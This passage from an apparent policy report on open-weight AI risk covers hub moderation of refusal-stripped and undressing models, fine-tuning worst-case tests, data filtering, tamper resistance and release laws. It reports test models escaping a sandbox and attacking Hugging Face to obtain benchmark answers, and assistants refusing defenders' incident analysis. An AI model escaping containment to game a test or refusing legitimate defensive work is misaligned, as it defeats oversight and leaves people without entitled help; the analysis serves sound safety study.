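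Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound, because apps marketed for sexual images would attract more such requests. But the figure may be too high for ordinary image editors, because someone who wants an undressed picture and gets an error may try a second wording or a second app, while someone who wants a background removed can easily go elsewhere. The figure also relies on a language model's classification of the requests, and the researchers checked only some of its answers.

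Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some app developers. It also reportedly said that it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. In a letter of 30 July, Senator Margaret Hassan asked the company to explain this (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities.

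Hugging Face could test whether an app can produce non-consensual intimate images before listing it. This would not require reading users' requests or building a single filter for 1.5 million apps with different code, which may well be impractical. An update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype of such a test, which the researchers used to find apps on Hugging Face that can produce these images. A European ban on AI systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such images is due to apply from 2 December 2026, which gives the company another reason to test apps.

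People also made these images without open models. In early 2026, they used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. That January, AI Forensics reported that undressing people without their consent accounted for most of the Grok use it had examined. These users didn't need to download anything or have technical skill, because xAI ran the model for them.

Every request passed through xAI, which could have blocked it, but its controls were too weak. Other closed providers' stricter filters did little to help the women in the photographs. A closed service with weak controls can do more harm than a downloadable model because it reaches people who would never install one. But xAI could change its filters for everyone at once, and it restricted the feature within weeks. Stability AI could not do that for copies of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded.

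### Text models without their refusals

Altered text models are now common too. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed. That was about 0.2% of all its models.

The count is a poor measure of danger because it misses untagged altered models and probably includes many small or old models that could barely help an attacker. Altered versions of the most capable models matter much more, and by November these included versions of GLM-5.3.

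Hugging Face prohibits content designed to damage systems or access them without authorisation, and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to a copy of the policy kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The company can remove such content immediately and close the uploader's account. In early October, it took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same developer's other altered version, which did not have those words in its name, stayed up, and users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Models from other uploaders also stayed up, including one described as built for offensive cybersecurity. The company did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

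A rule about a model's purpose is difficult to apply to a file of weights. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* acknowledges that assessing the risks of AI models takes more in-depth analysis than assessing static content. If moderators judge a model mainly by its name, uploaders will choose less revealing names, as the people who saved Civitai's models did.

Hugging Face could instead test how often a model refuses harmful requests. The maker of the GLM-5.3 version that stayed up claims it refuses 7.5% of them. But a ban based on refusal rates would also affect models that nobody has tampered with. Many developers publish raw models before training them to refuse anything, and even the finished GLM-5.2 complied with CAISI's exploit-development tasks.

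The makers of altered models argue that removing refusals does not make a model malicious. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it turns a model into "an answering machine", and he calls the original safety training censorship. He also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). His claim about demand is hard to check because a hub's operators do not know what people do with a model after downloading it.

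Defenders need models that will discuss attacks, as Hugging Face learned during its July break-in. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate flaws, but calls them "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Catherine Flick, a professor who studies ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks, because nobody controls a model after its release.

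Determined criminals can remove a model's refusals on their own, and simple prompting techniques often get past GLM-5.3's refusals without altering the model. Removing altered copies from a hub therefore mainly hinders people with little skill or patience. Woodward thinks there is still a difference between criminals altering a model for themselves and a popular website offering an altered one to everybody.

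For models that are useful to both legitimate users and abusers, restricting access may be a better compromise than removal. A hub could check who applicants are and refuse some of them, since merely requiring users to click "accept" doesn't stop abuse. The hub would then have to pay for identity checks, as closed providers already do, and any approved user could still upload the model elsewhere.

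### Licence restrictions in copies of copies

Some developers' licences forbid uses such as surveillance or malware. A hub could remove a model over a breach, but it would first have to know that the restriction applies, which becomes difficult when people build new models from old ones.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, examined more than 2.1 million models that were on Hugging Face in October 2025. They worked out which models people had made from which others, for instance by further training, compression or merging. For about 134,000 descendants of 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions, they checked whether the public licence information still showed any such restrictions.

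The share of derived models with a visible restriction halved every 1.31 steps of modification. Suppose a company forbids using its model for surveillance, a second developer trains the model further, and a third compresses the result. At that rate, about a third of such restrictions would still be visible after those two steps. After seven steps, only 9% of models had enough public evidence to determine whether a restriction applied. The original restriction may still be legally binding, but a company that wants to obey it may be unable to find out that it exists.

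Openness alone doesn't explain the decline. Xu and colleagues found that licences on PyPI, a large collection of Python software, also became less strict over the first two steps, but then levelled off. A software package lists the other packages it needs, so anyone can trace their licences, but a compressed model has no such record unless its maker writes one.

A hub could require better records. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule under which a model with no stated licence inherits its parent's. The rule did not extend the seven-step limit unless the hub enforced it in well over half of cases, because many families of models have no ancestor with a clear licence. A rule that gave every model a definite licence status, with "restrictive" as the default, worked better. It extended the limit to 8.5 steps on average when the hub enforced it in half of cases, and to almost 20 when the hub enforced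 it in three-quarters.

Such a rule would help honest companies most. A licence will not deter somebody who wants sexual pictures of a neighbour, and many models have no restrictions to pass on. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the top 500 open models use permissive licences. GLM-5.3's MIT licence is permissive. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) finds that licences written for AI models, some of which forbid uses such as surveillance, are kept in only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application. It advises developers who need compliance to use contracts or gated access as well.

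### What Nvidia is buying

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. By then, more than 200,000 companies were using the hub. Removing a model from Hugging Face affects more people than removing it from any smaller hub. This makes Hugging Face the most useful place to intervene, but also a new point where control is concentrated.

Hosting many models in one place makes a hub an attractive target. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the July intrusion, in which an autonomous AI system reached some internal datasets and service credentials. The company found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models. If someone had replaced a popular model with a sabotaged copy, thousands of companies might have downloaded it before anyone noticed.

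Hugging Face still has less power than a closed provider does, because the developer of a removed model can publish the files elsewhere.

Huang (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, promises in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the hub will stay open to every model builder and that users won't need Nvidia's chips. He lists safety among the things Nvidia can help improve, but announces no change to moderation. After the agreement, Hugging Face removed one version of GLM-5.3 and left similar ones up, so the deal has not yet made the hub's enforcement noticeably more consistent.

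Nvidia's commercial interests probably favour a permissive hub, because popular open models create demand for chips whatever people use the models for. But Nvidia has far more to lose from lawsuits than Hugging Face did on its own, and it needs government permission to export some of its best products. Payment companies got Civitai to ban models of real people within weeks, and governments could put similar pressure on Hugging Face through its new owner.

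Such pressure might finally get the sexual deepfake models removed. A government could also use it against models that break none of the hub's rules, such as Chinese ones that compete with American products. Users of those models would keep their copies and would probably upload them to a hub outside Nvidia's control.

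## Safeguards inside the weights: gpt-oss and filtered training data

People who download a model can discard its output classifier, so a developer that wants lasting protection has to build it into the weights. The developer can train the model to refuse, use training methods meant to make the refusals hard to undo, or keep hazardous material out of the training data so the model never learns it.

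### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model picks up most of its knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Later, refusal training teaches it to turn down certain requests but leaves the knowledge needed to answer them largely in place. Someone who has the weights can remove the refusals by training the model a little further or altering its internal calculations.

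*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen et al., 2025) measured the effect on two families of open models, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. It multiplied the rate at which each model complied with dangerous requests by the model's score on a multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while altered versions complied with up to 95% and their test scores hardly changed.

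The smallest Llama model answered about 55% of the biology questions correctly and the largest about 85%. If both complied with 95% of requests after their refusals were removed, their combined scores would be 0.52 and 0.81. With refusals intact, both would score below 0.05. Removing refusals adds more danger in a larger model because it can answer more questions correctly.

The test is a rough measure of knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the test's questions right. The smallest model may therefore know very little, in which case these scores understate the difference in knowledge between small and large models.

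A developer that tests only the version of a model it plans to publish mostly learns how well the refusals work. It has to remove those refusals before testing to estimate what an attacker could do.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this test. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

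The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a small system to find hidden text.

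They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, they also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Against o3 | One point better on one of four tests, worse on the other three | Level or worse on every test |
| Against open models | Level or slightly better on three tests, clearly better on one | No comparison |
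| Main weakness | Worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols | Completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints |

The extra cybersecurity training barely helped. Most failures came from general mistakes, such as giving up too early or wasting time on slow commands. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code on his own machine could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's network probably could not.

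According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether attackers could bring the model up to the High level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Its internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach High even after this training. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well. OpenAI therefore judged that the release would add little risk.

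This was a more serious test than other developers had reported. METR (2025), an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it and made 17 recommendations about the method. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's tally comes to eight. The disagreement seems to concern METR's request for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not publish them or show them to METR. Outsiders therefore can't check the conclusion that the model fell short of High.

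METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask METR whether to release the model. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, though METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. METR also noted that the test did not cover the case of a well-funded biology company retraining the model extensively and then publishing the improved weights.

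The reassuring result came from the model's limited ability, since the researchers had removed its refusals in the biology tests and it never refused in the cybersecurity tests. A similar test of a more capable model could easily come out differently. A year later, GLM-5.3 built working exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview.

### How small steps add up

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models depended on which ones were available at the time. On one biology test, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as Kimi K2, which was too new for an outside group to include in its tests for the same study. If OpenAI had finished its work a few weeks earlier, gpt-oss might have looked like a bigger advance on that test, even though its weights would have been just as dangerous.

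The comparison wasn't quite even, because OpenAI gave only its own model the extra training. The other open models could probably have scored higher with the same training, so gpt-oss may have added even less than the scores suggest.

The larger problem appears when many developers reason this way. Suppose a model that scores 60 on a biology test can give novices serious help, and the best open model scores 40. Each developer publishes a model only if it scores no more than 3 points above the best open model already available. If each release adds the full 3 points, the seventh reaches 61. With ten developers each publishing one model a year, this takes about eight months, and each developer can truthfully report that its release added little.

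Wallace and colleagues saw this danger and advised developers to consider absolute risk too, as OpenAI did when it asked about the High level.

A fixed limit raises a different problem once a developer has crossed it. If a model scoring 61 is already public, the developer of the next one can fairly argue that withholding it would protect hardly anyone. The limit is therefore most useful before anyone crosses it, when keeping to it means withholding a model that looks like only a small step beyond its rivals.

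Tse and colleagues propose that developers test most intensively when an open release exceeds the best closed models, and more lightly when it falls well below them. This saves effort on weak models, but the standard for comparison rises as closed models improve. A model that would have needed an outside audit in January could qualify for a simplified evaluation in December with the same abilities. Tse and colleagues also caution that a comparison on release day doesn't establish how much harm a model could do later, because other people can train it further.

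### Filtering the training data

Removing a model's refusals helps an attacker much less if the model never learned the dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats.

To find that text, they first searched every document for a list of suspicious terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data. In one version of the filter, a small classifier checked some of the rest and returned the harmless ones to the training data. A stricter version removed every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the total, including a good deal of ordinary science. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

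The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the biology test designed to prevent guessing tricks. The researchers saw no loss on tests of other subjects and common sense. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on papers about biological threats. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the safeguards added after pretraining.

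However, the models were weak even by 2025 standards, and the researchers stopped training once the model trained on unfiltered data got half the questions right. Two later studies looked at whether filtering works better or worse as models grow.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a model could still learn from the harmless parts of a text. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers filtered out medical content as a stand-in. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, reducing performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. Both methods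 worked better on larger models.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) reports the same trend in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of some models. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but just as much on other proteins.

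But further training on the removed sequences restored the lost ability. This took more computation for larger models, but cost no more than about $80 even for the largest. Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost an attacker who already had suitable text less than $100 in computing.

The cost of computing is therefore a weak obstacle, and the filter's value depends on how hard the missing data are to collect. Protein sequences are available in public databases. For the biology text, O'Brien and colleagues thought a good collection might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help, based on the harmless research dataset they had used, which came from a project costing more than $200,000. A hostile government could easily pay that and find the experts, but a novice working alone, whom a knowledgeable model would help most, probably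 could not.

*DETER* (2026) tests whether a developer can use hazardous text during pretraining to make the model worse at learning that subject later, instead of just leaving the text out.

### Where filtering fails

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered ones. Adding a safeguard that scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous topics made the filtered models worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

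This may matter less than it seems, since a person who can find the right paper can also read it. But a model that searches the web by itself could also find the paper. Human experts search their own field better than amateurs do, and models may likewise search better in fields they know. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. If it is true, a filtered model would be a worse research assistant even with a search engine.

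Filtering is harder to apply to hacking than to biology. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful general model, but attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge of software. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work for such closely linked skills. Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, so a filter that prevented it might also have made the model a much worse programmer. Filtering therefore offers little protection against the abilities behind the release of GLM-5.3.

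Filtering also seems to work poorly against bad behaviour that requires no special knowledge. Models trained without toxic text can still produce insults, and some are easier to trick than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can suppress precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not general tendencies.

Even in biology, how well filtering works depends on how thoroughly a developer applies it. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it reused an older filter for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. It then compared gpt-oss with its closed model o4-mini, which it had trained without the same cut. After researchers removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the cut had no substantial effect.

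This result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. If a fact appears in 40 documents and a developer discards half of them, 20 remain, which may be enough for a large model to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all the relevant documents. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways that hid a small effect. The comparison shows that we can learn little from a developer's statement that it filtered its data unless it also reports how much it removed and what the model still knows.

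### Attempts to make refusals last

Tamper-resistant training would be more convenient than filtering because a developer could apply it to a finished model. One method simulates an attacker's changes during training and trains the model to keep its safeguards despite them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented it as the first to hold up under the rigorous attacks its developers had tried.

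Later tests were less favourable. Casper and colleagues note that inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands of harmful training examples or more, but that the best defences last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. An attacker who knows the defence can choose a method its inventor didn't anticipate.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, tested nine kinds of alteration on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences, and searched for the most effective settings for each. It counted an alteration as successful only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. It rated answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or useless answer, to 1, for full and convincing help, and all 21 models could be pushed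 above 0.74.

The 2024 method did reduce the worst result by 0.12, but the model scored only about 18% on the general test, compared with 45% for the undefended version. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. Few developers would publish a model that performs this much worse, and few customers would want it.

The defences were more useful against mild alterations. When the researchers limited the attack to a short training run with 2% harmful data, one defence lowered a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could help a company that adapts an open model to its own business and doesn't want to remove the refusals, since even harmless training can weaken them.

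Hossain and colleagues tested mostly small models. In early experiments, two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, were about as easy to alter. The team did not test the leading models of late 2026, but the altered copies of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face suggest that greater size has not solved the problem. They also did not test data filtering, which remains the most durable known safeguard against tampering.

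### One unfiltered model is enough

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two, and a few of the six were describing later training stages instead of pretraining. Only OpenAI reported testing its model against deliberate alteration. No report mentioned tamper-resistant training. The reports for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of these measures, although developers may do more than they report.

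Careful filtering takes little compute, but it also removes useful science, and the developer may discover mistakes only after an expensive training run. Biologists may prefer a rival's model that is better at biology. The public benefits from the filtering only if people cannot get the same knowledge from another open model of similar ability. If eight developers publish such models and each independently has a 90% chance of filtering properly, the chance that at least one fails is 57%.

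Someone who wants help with a pathogen doesn't need to restore what filtering removed from one model if they can download an unfiltered one. Unfiltered models that are already public will remain available, so filtering the training data of future models can limit only the help they give beyond what existing models offer.

Developers could at least check each other's models. Anyone can download published weights and test what the model knows, before and after further training, whereas an outsider can't easily tell whether a host is running its classifier. But this check comes after publication, when people may already have copied the weights.

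## Policy proposals: release rules, duties for hosts and downstream defences

Governments can set conditions that developers must meet before publishing a model's weights, place duties on the companies that distribute or host the model afterwards, or strengthen whatever an attacker would target. How well each approach protects the public depends largely on how many people have to cooperate.

### The July 2026 letter

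Kimi K3's debut led to reports that some US officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Much of the industry objected. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter dated 24 July that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

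The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified copies are hard to trace. Their best argument against restrictions is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models they can run and adapt themselves. They add that closed models can also be breached, misused or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If the whole economy relies on a few such models, each is a single point of failure. Open weights also let a hospital or factory keep its own data and avoid dependence on one supplier.

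Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post that Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed limiting China's access to advanced chips, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

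He disagreed with the signatories about who gains most from broad access. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions, and objected to the idea that openness *necessarily* favours defenders. The letter makes the more cautious claim that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to safety.

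Both sides could be right about different harms. A software maker can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, so wide access to a model that finds flaws may help defenders more than attackers. But no one can immunise a population that fast. A rule that treats all open-weight models alike would be too strict for some dangers or too lax for others.

### Who gains from which rule

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free competitors threaten that business. The Next Web quotes a critic who said open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". Amodei denied that he wanted protection from competition, and his opposition to a ban supports that denial, because a ban would have helped Anthropic. But limits on chips and distillation would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

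The signatories have interests too. Nvidia would sell more chips if thousands of companies hosted their own models than if five providers served everyone, as The State of AI points out. Microsoft sells closed models and hosts open ones. Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten, which make money by hosting models, also signed, as did Hugging Face and Nathan Lambert's Interconnects AI. OpenAI and Google signed even though they depend on closed models as much as Anthropic does, so their signatures are somewhat better evidence that the case for open weights has merit. But signing required little of them, and refusing would have been unpopular.

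### The attack on Hugging Face

Supporters of open weights had a fresh example that month in the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which Forlini (2026) reconstructs in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. From 9 to 13 July, models that OpenAI was testing, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, broke out of a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to a hacking benchmark, taking about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

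Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the analysis before Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2. Hugging Face wrote that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that running GLM-5.2 on its own machines kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house.

The incident strongly supports the signatories' point about closed models. The attack came from models whose weights had never left OpenAI, and according to Reuters, OpenAI realised this only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the incident. Identity checks and customer monitoring did not apply because no customer was involved.

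The incident is weaker evidence that defenders need open-weight frontier models. GLM-5.2 helped to reconstruct the attack, but Hugging Face had already detected it by other means. An older open model was good enough for that work, and Amodei had no objection to less capable open models. Vetted access to a model with fewer filters would also have prevented the refusals if Hugging Face had obtained it before the attack, but it would not have kept the credentials in-house. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident.

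### Green, yellow and red releases

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues from Concordia AI and Z.ai, one of the developers that such rules would bind, wrote a set of them. They took a general risk framework that Concordia had written with Shanghai AI Lab and looked for measures that stop working once weights are public. For models of intermediate risk, the older framework relied on identity checks, filters on requests and answers, and oversight of where people used the model, none of which a developer can apply to a model that people have downloaded.

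The new framework therefore sets a stricter limit for open models. Developers should consider four things:

- where people might use the model
- who might misuse it
- what it could do after a well-funded expert had retrained it
- how well society could withstand the harm

A release is too risky when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. An open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because nobody can add a filter after release.

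The fourth consideration is sensible but awkward to apply. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but published weights reach every society at once. A country with well-maintained hospital computers gets the same file as a country with neglected ones. Applying the consideration strictly would mean setting the limit to suit the least prepared country, which would rule out many releases that richer countries could tolerate.

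The assessment puts each model in one of three zones. If the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has removed the model's refusals, the model is green and its developer can publish the weights. If the risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms, the model is yellow and the developer should release it in stages or restrict access. If the model is red, the developer should suspend the release. If a published model later turns out to be red, the developer can do little except help others prepare.

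Tse and colleagues give no test scores that would separate the zones, so developers have wide discretion. They present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release because Z.ai let security partners test it before publishing the weights, but they don't assign it a zone. To call it green, Z.ai would have to argue that a freely available model almost as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits poses a broadly acceptable risk. Lambert made a version of this argument, but the framework doesn't contain it.

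### Releasing weights in stages

Thinking Machines, an American developer of open-weight models, proposes a similar approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It suggests starting with API access for a small group, then opening the API to the public with monitoring. Next, users could fine-tune the model on the company's machines, which gives them much of the flexibility of open weights while the company can still revoke access. Last, the company would publish the weights, but only if the evidence from the previous stages supported doing so.

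Each stage of a gradual release gives defenders time and shows the developer how people try to misuse the model. A developer that sees many fraud attempts through its API learns things it could not have learned from benchmarks. But people planning serious misuse can wait for the weights, so seeing little misuse in the earlier stages is weak evidence that releasing the weights is safe.

Thinking Machines had recently published two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It had four outside organisations test Inkling, and trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. The altered versions offered no help with weapons or hacking that existing open models didn't already offer. The company acknowledges that this finding is "important but not sufficient", and that its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier. It has not yet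 said what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, or how to measure whether society is ready.

Some proposals would release weights without making them fully public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of openness, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, suggests that some future weights might be available only to verified users. This would preserve most of the research benefits, but every approved user would hold a copy that could leak. If 200 organisations each had an independent 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87%. Restricted downloads therefore work best when very few users are approved.

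### What the law requires of open models

The European Union, California and New York all regulate the most capable models, and none of them forbids publishing weights.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties apply to | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations from developers with revenue over $500 million | The same models as in California |
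| Treatment of open weights | Some exemptions, but none for models with systemic risk | No exemption | No exemption |
| Main duties before release | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks | Publish a risk framework and summaries of risk assessments | The same as in California |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Depends on the incident | 15 days | 72 hours |

The EU's open-source exemption is narrow. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) explains that the exemption removes the duties to draw up technical documentation and to give information to companies building on the model. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, developers qualify only if they publish the model's parameters and don't monetise it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that developers of open models with systemic risk must also take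 steps to keep them safe and secure.

Someone who modifies a model may become responsible for it as a provider, particularly if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who does the most to make a model dangerous will usually fall below this guideline threshold.

*California SB 53* (2025) defines deployment to include making a model available for "modification" or "copying", which covers publishing weights. The law lets developers exclude risk from information that people can already get elsewhere, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", so a developer can point to a textbook but not to a recent open-weight release. This prevents developers from justifying each release by its small marginal risk over the previous one while those increases add up to a large risk.

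Large developers must also follow the risk framework they publish. If a company promises not to release the weights of models above a certain level of ability, releasing them breaks the law. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These laws give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a company that promises less has fewer commitments it could violate.

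The thresholds may also miss capable open models. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations per active parameter per token. A model that uses 40 billion parameters at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European threshold and a fourteenth of the American threshold of 10²⁶. Later reinforcement learning adds to the total, but an efficient developer could still build a strong model without reaching the American threshold. California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies might one day require further legislation.

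A release rule would work fully only if every developer that can train a near-frontier model complied with it. There are still fairly few of these developers, perhaps one or two dozen, but they work under several governments. A rule can delay a capability at most until the best developer outside its reach catches up. Raschka estimates that in December 2026 the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one. If the US government had stopped every American company from publishing weights, the best model available for download would have been just as good.

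Amodei wrote that mandatory testing would have to be global and include China. He thought limited cooperation against biological weapons might be possible because China would benefit too. Z.ai's work on a release framework is modest evidence for his view, but Z.ai can ignore its own framework without penalty, and a rival might gain customers by releasing sooner.

### Duties for hosts and hubs

Tse and colleagues see hosting platforms and companies that deploy models as the main places left to check customers and monitor use once weights are public. They recommend that such companies set up their own procedures for managing risk, and they cite a Chinese standards committee's recommendation that open-source communities agree on prohibited uses and tell users about them. The California and New York laws define a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model, so a company that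 only hosts GLM-5.3 has no duties as a developer under either law.

A law could require hosts of the most capable models to run a classifier, keep logs for 30 days, verify large customers and act on warnings from developers. As with voluntary filtering, the main drawback would be lost customers. A law would reduce that loss because domestic competitors would have to filter too, but hosts could still lose customers to competitors abroad.

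Such duties would cover much ordinary use, but nobody publishes reliable figures for how much open-weight use goes through hosts. The share surely varies with model size. Most users of Kimi K3 probably need a host, whereas GLM-5.3 fits on a single server. If a suitable machine rents for $10 an hour, an attacker could run GLM-5.3 privately for a week for under $1,700. That cost would deter a teenager targeting his school, but it would hardly deter a criminal group.

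Cloud companies could check who rents their computing clusters. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required cluster operators to know their customers and be able to shut down training runs, according to a State Assembly analysis. The governor vetoed the bill.

Early failures under host duties can be corrected, which is an advantage over release rules. A host that ignores its duties for a year can still start filtering its customers' use of a model, but weights released in breach of a rule cannot be recalled. Regulators can therefore begin with the ten largest hosts and add others later. Hubs fall in between, because removing a model stops new downloads but leaves old copies in place.

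### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's CSET and a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in a 2025 essay that trying to stop capabilities from spreading is usually the wrong approach to misuse. The first developer to reach a capability spends a great deal, but matching it quickly becomes cheaper for others. Preventing its spread would require increasingly intrusive control over computers and their users. She proposed using the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she called the "adaptation buffer", to prepare for its spread.

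Published estimates of lead time suggest that this buffer lasts roughly three to ten months, which is too short for most legislation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and that its amended version takes effect in January 2027. A new open-weight model could catch up with the frontier while a law about it waits to take effect. The buffer is long enough to search for software flaws, install updates or change a screening system's settings, if the people and systems to do this are already in place.

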